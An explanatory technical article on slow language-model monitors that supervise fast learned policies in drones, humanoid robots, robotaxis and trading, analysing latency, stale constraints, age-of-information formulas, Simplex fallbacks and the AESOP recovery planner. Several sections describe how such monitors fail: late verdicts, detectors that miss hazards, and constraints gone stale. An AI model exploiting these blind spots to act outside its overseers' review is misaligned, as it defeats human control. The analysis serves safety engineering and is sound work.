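# Slow reasoning monitors over fast learned policies, and the problem of stale constraints

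## What does it mean for a slow model to supervise a fast one?

Many automated systems split their work between a fast component and a slow one. The fast component, usually a neural network trained for the task, chooses actions such as motor commands, market orders or computer commands. The slow component, often a large language model that reasons at length before it answers, limits those actions or judges whether they are safe. Engineers accept the difference in speed because the models with the broadest judgement need seconds to answer, while a moving robot needs a new command many times a second. As a result, the slow component always judges a past state of the world, and its answer may not fit the present one.

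*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated quadrotor that carries a package to a landing site and recomputes its controls every tenth of a second. Its controller can avoid collisions but cannot detect that a flat, reachable landing site is covered in burning debris. The system therefore sends a text description of the scene to a language model, which is asked whether the drone should continue or divert, and where to. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer. At the drone's average speed of about 2.5 metres a second, that is nearly four metres of flight and fifteen control commands. When queried over the network from a real drone's onboard computer and told to write out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At the same speed, a drone would travel about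 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4's answer.

### Terms

The *fast policy* is the learned component that chooses actions at the speed the task requires. In the drone, a conventional optimiser does this job, but the timing problem is the same. The *slow monitor* reasons more deliberately to limit or judge the policy, and takes longer than one action to answer. Any limit it places on the policy is a *constraint*: a forbidden region, a spending cap, a permission or a veto.

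*Latency* runs from the monitor's observation of the world to the moment its answer takes effect, so it includes more than the model's thinking time. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots that general-purpose AI models operate, approximate the delay of one decision as

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}}),$$

where N is the number of calls the decision needs and the terms in brackets are the time each call spends in the model, in any tool it uses (an object detector, for instance) and on the network.

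The *update period* is the time between one constraint taking effect and the next replacing it. It can be far longer than the latency. A trading firm that takes one minute to calculate a position limit, and does so once a day, has a latency of one minute and an update period of one day. The *age* of a constraint is the time since the observation it is based on. A constraint becomes *stale* when it stays in force although the facts that justified it have changed in a way that matters. An old constraint is not necessarily stale, since a ban on flying over a school may still be sound after a year. A judgment that a landing pad is clear, however, may be wrong after two seconds.

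Review is *blocking* if the action waits for the monitor's verdict, and *non-blocking* if the policy continues while the monitor works, in which case the verdict may come after the action. Either way, the system needs a *fallback*, a simpler action or controller, trusted in advance, that takes over when no usable answer is available. The real drone had two fallbacks, landing at an alternative site and hovering in a holding zone. Each took it to a *recovery region*, a set of states in which it could remain safely. Its controller kept a recovery region within reach while the language model was still working.

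### Three forms of supervision

The most direct way to supervise a policy is to judge each action. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such checkpoints for robots: a "decision gate" that screens plans before the robot commits to them, and an "action gate" that checks or modifies each motor command before it reaches the motors. When review is blocking, the robot waits for approval, so every action is checked. But the wait also means that an approval can be out of date by the time the robot acts, if the scene has changed since the monitor observed it. Stopping isn't always safe either. In the paper's example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A gate that simply rejects the plan leaves the robot frozen in mid-motion, holding the pan.

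Many robot simulators hide the effects of this delay because they pause the world while the model thinks. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark, RT-Safe, that ran the same kind of test with the world paused and with it moving. When the world kept moving, the robots completed about as many tasks, but collisions rose 12.3-fold, and the share of runs that finished without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. The models in that test were choosing actions, not reviewing them, so the figures do not measure a monitor's performance, but a blocking monitor adds the same kind of pause to the control loop.

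Non-blocking review removes the pause, but a correct verdict can then arrive after the harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to robots whose policies map images and instructions directly to movement, points out that added computation can make a correct safety decision useless in emergencies that last milliseconds. The delay matters less when someone can undo the action, so a late verdict is still useful for a draft e-mail but not for a dropped pan.

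The monitor can instead set a limit that holds until another replaces it. A mechanism that needs little computation enforces the limit at every step, so the policy never waits for the monitor. In FORTRESS and CORE, two of the systems that Dong and colleagues review, a model recognises a hazard and marks out a region of space, and a planner or a mathematical filter on the controls then keeps the robot away from it. This approach exposes a system to stale constraints. If the hazard moves, the filter still keeps the robot away from the old region as strictly as before. The robot may then enter a place that has become dangerous, or avoid one that has become safe.

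Kim and colleagues' solution to the hot pan case shows how to avoid this. They propose that the robot continue, but with a keep-out zone that follows the child. The zone is one metre wide at the side of the body, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough if collision were the only risk. A slow model can judge that a hot pan needs more room than a cold one, because that stays true for as long as the pan is hot. But the child's position can change before a slow model responds, so something has to track it at close to the speed of control.

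In the remaining form, the slow monitor runs only when an alarm triggers it. Sinha and colleagues' drone compares each scene with a store of scenes from normal operation, using a small language model that turns text into numerical vectors. This comparison and the object detection that feeds it can together run about nineteen times a second on the drone's own computer, and only an unfamiliar scene triggers the large model. This saves a great deal of computation, but if the detector misses a hazard, the large model never examines it. Dong and colleagues list three separate ways for supervision during execution to fail: the condition being checked may not cover the failure, the system may notice a violation late, or recovery may no longer be possible by the time it does. Even when the alarm comes in time, the large model takes time to answer, and its answer is about the scene as it was when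 the alarm was raised.

One remedy is to let the detector take some actions itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a design in which a lightweight event monitor watches the user, the robot's body and its surroundings at a high rate. The monitor interrupts the slow reasoning model when an event may change the task. If a person steps into the workspace or the robot hits something, the monitor can immediately slow or stop the motion under preset rules, and the reasoning model processes the event afterwards. The first response then doesn't depend on the slow model's latency, but it is only as good as the preset rules.

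### Planning for a policy and supervising it

In a very common robotics design, a slow model supplies the goals and a fast one works out the motion. This resembles supervision but mostly is not. Engineers call the slow model System 2 and the fast one System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for slow and fast thinking.

The robotics company Figure uses this pattern in its humanoid robots. Its 2025 system, *Helix*, pairs a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which runs seven to nine times a second, with an 80-million-parameter policy that issues 200 commands a second. The large model condenses the scene and the user's instruction into a vector and writes it to shared memory. At every step, the small model reads the latest vector along with a fresh camera image. The vector is always older than the image, so during training Figure offset the two models' inputs by the delay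 it expected on the real robot.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a successor to Helix that controls the whole body and adds a third layer, which handles balance and contact a thousand times a second. Its System 2 turns a request such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it into a sequence of goals. In Figure's description, System 2 has no veto. It can replace a goal, and the policy will normally change course, but no mechanism compares a joint command with System 2's judgement or halts the motion if they conflict. In the original Helix, the fast policy itself estimates how much of the task is complete. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports on a newer version, Helix 2.5, which completed 56% of its household tasks in homes from which it had no training data. That report also mentions no veto.

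A goal affects the robot only through the policy. If the policy takes a dangerous route to it, the planner can only issue another goal, which the policy may also pursue badly. A constraint, by contrast, applies whatever the policy outputs. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, every plan and command must pass through a guardrail before it reaches the robot's body. They also want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Helix would not meet that condition either, because Figure trained its two parts together, using the fast policy's errors to correct the slow model as well.

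Some planners can intervene in a limited way. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a slow "orchestrator" model gives instructions to a fast policy, and a success detector ends each sub-task when it appears complete. One category of failure in that system is the detector ending a sub-task too early or too late. But the detector judges progress, not safety. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish monitors, which track how a task is going, from guardrails, which look for safety violations and have a veto. Only five of the 41 systems they compare are guardrails. They also cite a controlled experiment in which robots finished fewer long tasks when the planner decided that a step was over than when a separate detector did. This suggests that planning and monitoring are different skills, though the comparison somewhat favored the detector, which had access to the simulator's internal state.

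Most "slow thinking" layers in robots exist to get the task done, so having one does not mean that a robot is supervised.

### Timescales

The number of actions the policy takes before the monitor answers is the monitor's latency divided by the time between actions. For a planner such as Helix, the interval between new goals replaces latency in this calculation.

| System | One fast action | One slow answer | Actions in that time | Source |
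|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated delivery drone | 0.1 s | 1.5 s (time allowed) | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Real drone, GPT-3.5 | about 0.1 s | 3.1 s (mean) | about 31 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Real drone, GPT-4 | about 0.1 s | 18.9 s (mean) | about 189 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Helix humanoid (planner, no veto) | 0.005 s | 0.11–0.14 s (between goals) | 22–29 | Figure |
| Learned robot policy and a large general model, 2026 | about 0.2 s per decision | tens of seconds per call | roughly 100 or more | Dong and colleagues |

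Trading and software agents have the same structure but operate at different speeds. A trading program can send and cancel orders much faster than any robot discussed here moves. An AI agent working on a computer acts at an irregular pace, since a single command may rename a file or start a program that runs for hours. The number of commands is therefore a poor measure of how much has changed.

A faster monitor helps if everything else stays the same, but it seldom does. If the drone's wait falls from 1.5 seconds to 0.15 while its control rate rises from ten commands a second to a hundred, fifteen commands still go out before the verdict. For a drone, the distance it covers while it waits matters more than the number of commands, and correcting its course more often without flying faster is, if anything, safer. But if the operator responds to the quicker monitor by flying ten times as fast,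 the drone again covers nearly four metres before it has an answer. In trading or software work, the number of actions matters directly because each one may itself change the situation, by adding to a position or deleting a file, and a faster policy takes more of them between reviews.

Developers are also tempted to use any gain in speed to improve judgement instead of reducing latency. Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models could tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in written scenes from an air taxi's flight. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when it answered immediately and 90% when it reasoned first, but reasoning takes time. GPT-4 is long out of date, yet Dong and colleagues report that a call to a large model in late 2026 still takes tens of seconds. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, and much of that improvement comes from letting them think for longer.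 Even if a model thought instantly, the tool calls and the network would take as long as before.

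## How does a constraint go stale, and how much does its age matter?

Latency is harmless if the facts behind a constraint don't change in the meantime. They can change in four ways: the environment changes on its own, the policy's own actions use up the margin the constraint allowed, someone changes the underlying rule or permission, or the policy enters a situation the rule wasn't written for. A faster monitor helps a great deal when the environment is changing, but hardly at all when the rule never fitted the situation.

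### Where the changes come from

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, tested seven navigation systems for robots that follow written instructions through buildings with simulated pedestrians. They ran each system twice, once with the simulator paused while the models computed and once with the pedestrians still walking. All seven reached their goals less often when the pedestrians kept walking. NaVid, a video model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest collision rate with the simulator paused, at 11.8%. With the pedestrians still walking, its rate was 32.1%, higher than the rates of two older systems that use no large model. These systems were choosing routes, but a monitor's verdict goes out of date in the same way.

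*DynamicVLA* (2026) describes the same gap for a robot arm, whose target keeps moving while the model reasons. It addresses the gap by shrinking the model to 0.4 billion parameters. Shrinking the model is less attractive for a monitor, which is used for its broad judgement.

In *TIC-VLA* (2026), a study of robot navigation, the slow model's advice can stop matching the robot's own state as well as its surroundings. For example, permission to turn left at the next door refers to a different door once the robot has passed the first one.

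A trading policy can overrun its limit in a similar way. Suppose a firm allows a position of 1,000 shares, and the monitor sees that the policy holds 600 and permits it to buy 400 more. If the policy buys 300 while the monitor is working and then uses the full permission, it ends up with 1,300. The faster the policy trades, the sooner the permission goes stale. A simple fix is to state the limit as a total of 1,000 shares instead of an allowance of 400, and to have a counter beside the policy track the holding.

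Even a very recent constraint can become stale when a rule changes. If an administrator withdraws an AI agent's access to a database just after the monitor has checked it, the agent may keep acting on a permission it no longer has. Search engines have long had this problem with their copies of web pages, which owners change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how often a search engine should revisit pages. A stored permission is also a copy, so unless the owner sends notice of a change, whoever relies on the copy must check again to discover it.

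### Too loose and too tight

The remaining cause is a situation that nobody wrote the rule for. One arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for remote confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some answers came late. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopping mid-ride, several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

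Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and found that it worked in smaller outages, but it no longer suited a large fleet in a citywide blackout. Quicker answers to the cars' confirmation requests would have eased the jam, but Waymo also chose to send the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with less delay.

The rule had become too tight. A constraint that is too loose exposes the system to danger, whereas one that is too tight usually wastes time. In San Francisco it did more harm because the stopped cars added to the congestion. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each car is treated as independent. A tight constraint can therefore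 also block the way out of a problem, so an operator who responds to every doubt with a stricter rule is not always making the system safer.

### How old a constraint gets

Suppose that each review has latency L and that a new constraint takes effect every T seconds. When a constraint takes effect, the observation behind it is already L seconds old. Its age then grows by one second every second until the next constraint replaces it. At that moment the age has reached L + T, and it falls back to L. A graph of the age over time looks like the teeth of a saw, with an average height of

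$$\text{average age} = L + \frac{T}{2}.$$

With L = 2 seconds and T = 4 seconds, the age runs from 2 to 6 seconds and averages 4.

If a single monitor starts each review as soon as it has finished the last, T equals L. If each review takes 20 seconds, the policy's constraints are between 20 and 40 seconds old, and 30 on average. An operator can run several copies of the monitor and start a new review every five seconds, which lowers the maximum age to 25 seconds. More copies can't bring the age below 20 seconds, because each review still takes that long.

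### How often a constraint is outdated

Age becomes more informative when it is combined with an estimate of how quickly the relevant facts change. Suppose that changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second, and that any one of them makes the constraint wrong until the next update. The probability that no change has occurred since an observation of age a is then e^(−ra). Averaging this over all ages from L to L + T gives the share of time for which the constraint is still right:

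$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{L}^{L+T} e^{-ra}\,da \;=\; e^{-rL}\,\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

The outdated share is whatever remains:

$$\text{outdated share} = 1 - e^{-rL}\,\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

If a relevant change occurs every ten seconds on average (r = 0.1), with L = 2 and T = 4, the constraint is outdated about 32% of the time. With an instantaneous monitor (L = 0) and the same update period, this falls to about 18%. Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the formula for the L = 0 case for web pages.

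More frequent updates cannot fully make up for a slow answer. As T shrinks towards zero, the outdated share falls only to 1 − e^(−rL). At r = 0.1, that is 18% for a latency of two seconds and 86% for twenty. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated that keeping a copy correct 80% of the time takes about two checks for every change. At the same r, that means an update every 4.6 seconds if answers are instantaneous, or about every half second if the latency is two seconds.

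When changes are rare compared with the age, the outdated share is roughly r(L + T/2), or the rate of change times the average age. An extra second of latency should therefore do about twice as much damage as an extra second between updates. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a ratio surprisingly close to this in *RAVEL*. Their robot arm combines a large vision-language model, which interprets the scene, with a faster module that generates movements. In simulated trials with moving objects to grasp, they separately varied the age of the image when the large model processed it and the interval between refreshes of that model's output. With both at two control steps, the arm succeeded in 46.89% of 450 episodes. Raising the image's age to eight steps cut success by 15.8 percentage points, to 31.11%. Raising the refresh interval to eight steps cut it by 8.7 points, to 38.22%, a little over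 half as large a loss. The large model was guiding the arm and had no veto, and two comparisons can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that designers with a choice should shorten the latency first.

The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this for the web by collecting about 720,000 pages from 270 sites every day for four months, and the intervals between changes matched the assumption well. Streets and markets are less regular, because trouble tends to come in bursts. Suppose that r is 0.01 for 90% of the time and 0.91 for the other 10%, in spells much longer than the constraint's age, so that the average is still 0.1. With L = 2 and T = 4, the constraint is outdated 4% of the time in the calm spells and 96% of the time in the busy ones. The overall share is 13%, well below the 32% for a steady rate,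 but the monitor is almost useless during the busy spells.

### Safety margins

For a physical hazard, engineers often need to plan for the worst case instead of the average. If an obstacle can move no faster than v, then by the time a constraint is replaced the obstacle may have moved

$$\text{margin} = v\,(L+T)$$

from the place where the monitor observed it. For someone walking at 1.5 metres a second, with L = 2 and T = 4, this comes to 9 metres. A keep-out zone fixed around the person's observed position must extend that far in every direction, on top of whatever distance would be needed if the information were current.

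Few rooms would leave a robot space to work around a zone of that size. The margin keeps the constraint from being too loose, but makes it too tight for most of the time it is in force. A zone that grew with the constraint's age would be less wasteful, since it would start at 3 metres and reach 9 only at the end. Even 3 metres is a lot indoors, but at the same walking speed, the child in the hot pan example would leave a fixed one-metre zone in 0.7 seconds.

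If the constraint describes space relative to the robot, such as "the five metres ahead are clear", the calculation has to add the robot's speed to the obstacle's. The same calculation works for spending and trading limits. A policy that can buy at most 50 shares a second can add 300 in six seconds, so a monitor that relies on its last observation of the holding has to set its limit 300 shares below the true maximum.

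L and T in this formula must be the longest values that can occur, which can be well above the typical ones. On Chen and colleagues' real robot, the 95th-percentile age of actions was 30% to 48% above the median, depending on the control method. The margin also protects only against things that move at a limited speed from a place where the monitor observed them. It may not cover a person who comes through a door, because that person may not have been in the last image, and it doesn't cover a withdrawn permission, because that change involves no movement.

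### Asking too often

Sending the monitor more requests keeps constraints fresher only up to a point, after which the requests queue up and the answers get older. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed this in 2012 for messages in a network, using a measure called the *age of information*, which is the time since the creation of the newest message received. For a constraint in force, this is the same as its age. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the research that followed.

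The simplest case is a monitor that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests come at random moments, and review times vary randomly around an average of 1/μ (both follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare). The *load* ρ is the rate of requests divided by the rate at which the monitor can handle them. The average age is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right).$$

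The 1 in the brackets is the time for the review. The 1/ρ term comes from the gaps between requests, and is large when requests are rare. The last term comes from queueing and grows without limit as the load approaches 100%. The average age is lowest at a load of about 53%, so a monitor may look badly underused, idle almost half the time, when its answers are as fresh as possible. The average age at that load is about 3.5 review times, compared with 10.2 at 90% load.

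Keeping only the newest waiting request in the queue removes much of the penalty. The table compares the two arrangements for a monitor that takes two seconds on average, using the formulas in Yates and colleagues' survey.

| Load | Average age, all requests in order | Average age, newest waiting request only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| 53% | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |
| 90% | 20.4 s | 5.0 s |
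| 99% | 200 s | 4.8 s |

Abandoning a review as soon as a newer observation arrives works when review times follow the exponential distribution, but it can fail badly when every review takes about the same time, because the monitor keeps starting again. If three observations arrive on average in the time one review takes, only about one review in twenty is completed.

Dropping old requests makes sense when they all concern the same question, such as whether a landing site is clear, because the newest observation replaces the earlier ones. It doesn't work when each request is for approval of a separate action. The stopped cars in San Francisco were at different junctions, so answering only the newest request would not have released the other cars. The blackout also shows why an average load well below capacity gives little protection. It changed conditions on the streets and filled the queue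 at the same time, so answers were slowest when the cars most needed them.

### What age leaves out

Two constraints of the same age can differ greatly in how far they have drifted from the truth. Yates and colleagues describe how the error in an estimate grows with age for systems that engineers call stable and unstable. In the simplest version, a quantity is multiplied by a fixed number c at each step and then disturbed by random noise with variance σ². After n steps without a new observation, the average squared error is

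$$\sigma^2\left(1 + c^2 + c^4 + \dots + c^{2(n-1)}\right).$$

If c is 0.9, the system is stable and old disturbances die away, so doubling the constraint's age from ten steps to twenty raises the error only from 4.6σ² to 5.2σ². If c is 1.1, the system is unstable and disturbances grow, so the same doubling raises the error from 27σ² to 211σ².

A more basic objection is that age keeps rising even when nothing has changed. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, point out that a monitor with perfect knowledge of a machine's state still pays a growing penalty under this measure. The obvious alternative, counting the time for which the monitor is wrong, has a different flaw. It treats each moment of error alike, although a machine that has been overheating unnoticed for an hour is in more danger than one that has just started to. Their measure multiplies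 a penalty for being wrong by a penalty that grows with time. In its simplest form,

$$\text{age of incorrect information} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the estimate is right} \\ t - V(t) & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where t is the present time and V(t) is the last time the estimate was right. A constraint that is an hour old and still correct scores zero. One that is five seconds old and has been wrong for the last four scores four. Ten separate errors of one second each add up to 5 over time, while a single error of ten seconds adds up to 50. Other versions ignore small errors, or errors too short to matter.

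The age of incorrect information also accounts better for the monitor's mistakes. When a new but incorrect constraint replaces an old one, the ordinary age falls back to L even though the situation hasn't improved. The age of incorrect information falls to zero only when the constraint is correct.

How the policy uses old information also matters. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of running a model on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each task. With a simple method that computed new actions while executing old ones, the median observation was 236 milliseconds old when the robot acted on it. With VLASH, which accounts for the state the robot will be in when the action starts, it was 244 milliseconds old. Yet VLASH grasped a cube from a moving conveyor belt in 90% of attempts, compared with 20% for the simple method. Their own method, RAVEL, cut the age to 118 milliseconds and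 succeeded in 95%. In returning a table-tennis ball, where timing is tighter, the simple method succeeded in 5% of attempts, VLASH in 25% and RAVEL in 75%. Compensating for the delay worked nearly as well as reducing it for the conveyor belt, whose motion is easy to predict, but much less well for the ball.

A policy needs the length of a delay to compensate for it. In a simulated test, Chen and colleagues changed only the age given to RAVEL's fast module, leaving out the time the large model had spent computing, so that the module treated each new output as current. The success rate fell from 44.89% to 16.67%. A constraint should therefore carry the time of the observation it is based on, because its arrival time makes it look newer than it is.

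Fresher guidance can also improve some outcomes more than others. In Hu and colleagues' own system, the slow model passes partial results to a fast planner while it is still reasoning. This cut the time per update from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds, and robots reached their goals in 34.8% of runs, compared with 24.8% when the planner waited for the complete answer. But collisions with people barely changed, at 29.3% and 29.7%. In both versions, a separate component checked possible paths against the current camera view, which may be why the age of the guidance had so little effect on collisions.

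Age is especially misleading when an alarm triggers the monitor. Yates and colleagues note that if the timing of observations depends on what is being observed, the error is no longer necessarily a function of age. A long silence from a reliable detector is evidence that nothing relevant has happened, so an old constraint deserves more trust than its age suggests. Silence is very weak evidence if the detector misses hazards.

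Calculating the age of incorrect information is difficult in practice because it requires knowing the true state. Maatouk and colleagues analyse a sender that has access to both the true state and the receiver's estimate of it. If a robot had a component that could always tell whether the monitor's judgement was still correct, it would have little need for the monitor. Developers can calculate the measure in simulation or from recordings, but during operation they usually have to rely on the judgement's age and an estimate of how fast conditions change.

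The best way to divide a monitor's time depends on how staleness is measured. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out the best schedule for five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with only five checks a day to share among them. The schedule that keeps the most items up to date never checks the item that changes five times a day, because the result of each check would go out of date so quickly. The schedule that minimises the average time since an outdated item changed checks that item the most, though only slightly more than the others. A safety monitor can safely leave the fastest-changing fact unchecked only if something faster, such as a position tracker, is monitoring it.

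## How can a robot stay safe while its monitor is still thinking?

Even with recent constraints, a robot sometimes has to keep moving for several seconds before its monitor responds. The robot is safe only if it can still act on the response when it arrives. Well before language models existed, control engineers addressed a version of this problem by letting an untrusted controller run while a trusted one was ready to take over.

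### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a safe way to change a machine's control software while the machine is running. The architecture has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but may contain faults, a simple fallback that performs less well but engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) explains in a dissertation on the architecture that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

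A learned policy suits the role of the untrusted controller, since nobody can check in advance everything it might do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one such system, by Musau and colleagues. It computes the states a learned controller could reach in the near future and gives control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe.

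Some software can safely switch after a mistake. A program can check whether an untrusted algorithm has sorted a list correctly and, if it hasn't, discard the result and run a slower, proven algorithm. A robot can't discard a motion it has already made, so its decision module has to switch before anything goes wrong.

It has to act earlier than one might expect. A robot one centimetre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but if it is moving fast, no fallback can save it. The decision module therefore has to keep the robot among its *recoverable* states, those from which the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose that the module checks the robot every Δ seconds, and that a switch takes effect δ seconds after the check. If the module lets the policy continue now, its next chance comes in Δ seconds, and the fallback will not be in control until Δ + δ seconds from now. The policy may therefore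 continue only if

$$\text{every state it could reach within } \Delta + \delta \text{ seconds is recoverable.}$$

For a robot driving towards a wall at its top speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, the distance to the wall must be more than

$$v(\Delta + \delta) + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 2 metres a second, with b = 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs one metre to brake. With Δ and δ both at a tenth of a second, the module has to switch when the wall is 1.4 metres away. If it switched at one metre, the robot would travel another 20 centimetres before braking and hit the wall at about 0.9 metres a second.

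The same formula shows why a slow reasoning model makes a poor decision module. If the model takes 20 seconds per answer and starts each review as soon as it finishes the last, the robot needs 81 metres of clear space. But a fast decision module usually checks only quantities such as position and speed, which can't be used to tell whether a landing site is on fire. A robot that needs the slow model's judgement therefore has to stay in a state it can recover from while it waits.

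### Keeping every option open

Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone does this with a controller called AESOP. The fast part is the anomaly detector described earlier. In its simplest version, the anomaly score of a scene with vector e is

$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

where the e_i are the vectors of the recorded normal scenes. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a scene identical to a recorded one scores −1 and a less familiar scene scores higher. In their main tests, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the normal scenes scored below it. About one normal scene in twenty would therefore raise a false alarm, which costs the drone a query and some time.

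The controller plans several paths at every step. One leads to the destination, and each of the others leads to a different recovery region, such as a field or a car park. It plans T steps ahead, under two conditions:

- The path to the destination and all the recovery paths begin with the same command. The drone can then take its next step towards the destination without losing its ways out.
- All the recovery paths share their first K steps, where K is the longest time that the language model may take to answer.

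Until the detector raises an alarm, the drone executes only the first command of the path to its destination and then plans again. After an alarm, the controller sends the language model the scene and a list of the recovery regions still within reach. After k steps of waiting, the recovery paths have to share only the next K − k steps, and the planning horizon shrinks to T − k steps. In the simulation, the drone slowed and descended during this time. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its flight or follows the path to the chosen region.

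Sinha and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, the drone always stays within its physical limits and always has at least one recovery region within reach. They also prove that if the language model chooses a region, the drone reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm (4.1 seconds in the simulation) and stays there.

The theorem assumes that at least one recovery path exists at the start, that the drone moves exactly as its model predicts, and that the language model answers within K steps. It also assumes that the drone can stay in a recovery region indefinitely after reaching it. If a valid path to a region exists now, the rest of that path is still valid one step later, and the last assumption means the drone can extend it by staying in the region for one more step. The same argument applies at each step, so a recovery path exists at every later step.

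A test of 500 simulated flights showed how much the delay matters. In each, a hazard that required a diversion appeared at a random moment one to four seconds after the start, and K was 1.5 seconds. A naive planner, which looked for a recovery path only once it had the monitor's answer, reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. A planner that kept recovery paths available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and AESOP succeeded in 100%.

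The low figure for the planner that ignored the delay is the most informative, because it shows that always having a way out is not enough if the one the monitor chooses is no longer available when its answer arrives. In one of that planner's flights, the language model chose a grassy field that had been within reach when the alarm sounded. The drone had flown on normally while it waited for the answer, and by then it could reach only a rooftop and a car park, so it crash-landed.

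AESOP's perfect score is less surprising, because it follows from the theorem whenever the assumptions hold. The test adds some evidence that the assumptions needn't hold exactly, since the simulated drone had more complicated physics than the planner's simplified model. But a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the region that the language model chose, whether or not that was a good choice.

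### How long is K?

The 1.5-second limit was optimistic even in 2024. Sinha and colleagues based it on another group's figure for GPT-4 with conversational prompts. In their own timing test, GPT-4 averaged 18.88 seconds when it reasoned step by step, nearly 13 times the limit. They therefore used GPT-3.5 on the real drone, with K set to 4.3 seconds.

Newer models are still slower than the policies they monitor. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety checks for robot arms, found that GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check. A task needed ten or more checks, which meant over three minutes of waiting, so the study used faster, more specialised models instead.

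Raising K on its own means the regions must be closer together. In the 500 flights, the drone planned four seconds ahead and could move at no more than 1.5 metres a second along any axis. After 1.5 seconds on the shared stretch, it had 2.5 seconds left, enough to cover 3.75 metres along each axis. It could therefore keep two regions within reach only if the gap between them was at most 7.5 metres along each axis. With K at 3.5 seconds and the same horizon, the gap could be no more than 1.5 metres.

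A longer planning horizon relaxes this limit but makes each planning problem larger. To wait 18.9 seconds and still have 2.5 seconds to reach a region, the drone would have to plan more than 21 seconds ahead. Throughout the wait, it would also have to stay close to every region being kept available. With answers that slow, a drone running AESOP would often do little more than hover.

### Where the guarantee fails

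Sinha and colleagues set K to 4.3 seconds because 95% of the answers to 500 timed queries arrived within that time, so about one answer in twenty should be late. No answer was late in their flights, but they made few queries. The drone has to choose a path when the shared stretch ends, even if no answer has arrived, and they left open how it should choose in that case.

In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, the ship holds its position and alerts its remote operators if the model times out or gives an invalid answer. A default region would work for AESOP too, because every recovery path is still available at step K. The drone would reach the region safely, but no one would have judged whether the region itself was safe.

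The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that the fast detector misses. In scenes from a driving simulator, a detector built on MPNet, a language model with 110 million parameters, caught 69% of the anomalies, while one built on Mistral, with 7 billion, caught 95%. But Mistral was too slow for the controller. On the drone's computer it took 0.32 seconds per scene, three times the length of a control step, whereas MPNet took 0.028 seconds.

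In that test, both detectors used lists of the objects in each scene that Sinha and colleagues had corrected. When Mistral used the uncorrected output of an object detector, its accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. The researchers attribute this largely to the simulator's artificial-looking images, which confused the object detector, so the drop may be smaller with a real camera.

Combining several detectors helps only to a degree. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a vision system that guides aircraft landings. The system erred on about 20% of ordinary test images. Combining two monitors cut the share of images with undetected errors to 12.7%, but caused many false alarms.

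A safety filter that responds to unfamiliar scenes can react too weakly when its images arrive late. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened to an existing filter while a robot carried a tomato in a dustpan. According to the study, this was probably because an old image of a normal scene still looks normal.

Recovery regions can also become unsafe. The theorem requires only that the drone be physically able to stay in a region, so a field still qualifies when children run onto it. On the real drone, the language model detected that other drones occupied both landing sites and sent the drone to the holding zone. But its choice could reflect only what was in the scene at the time of the alarm.

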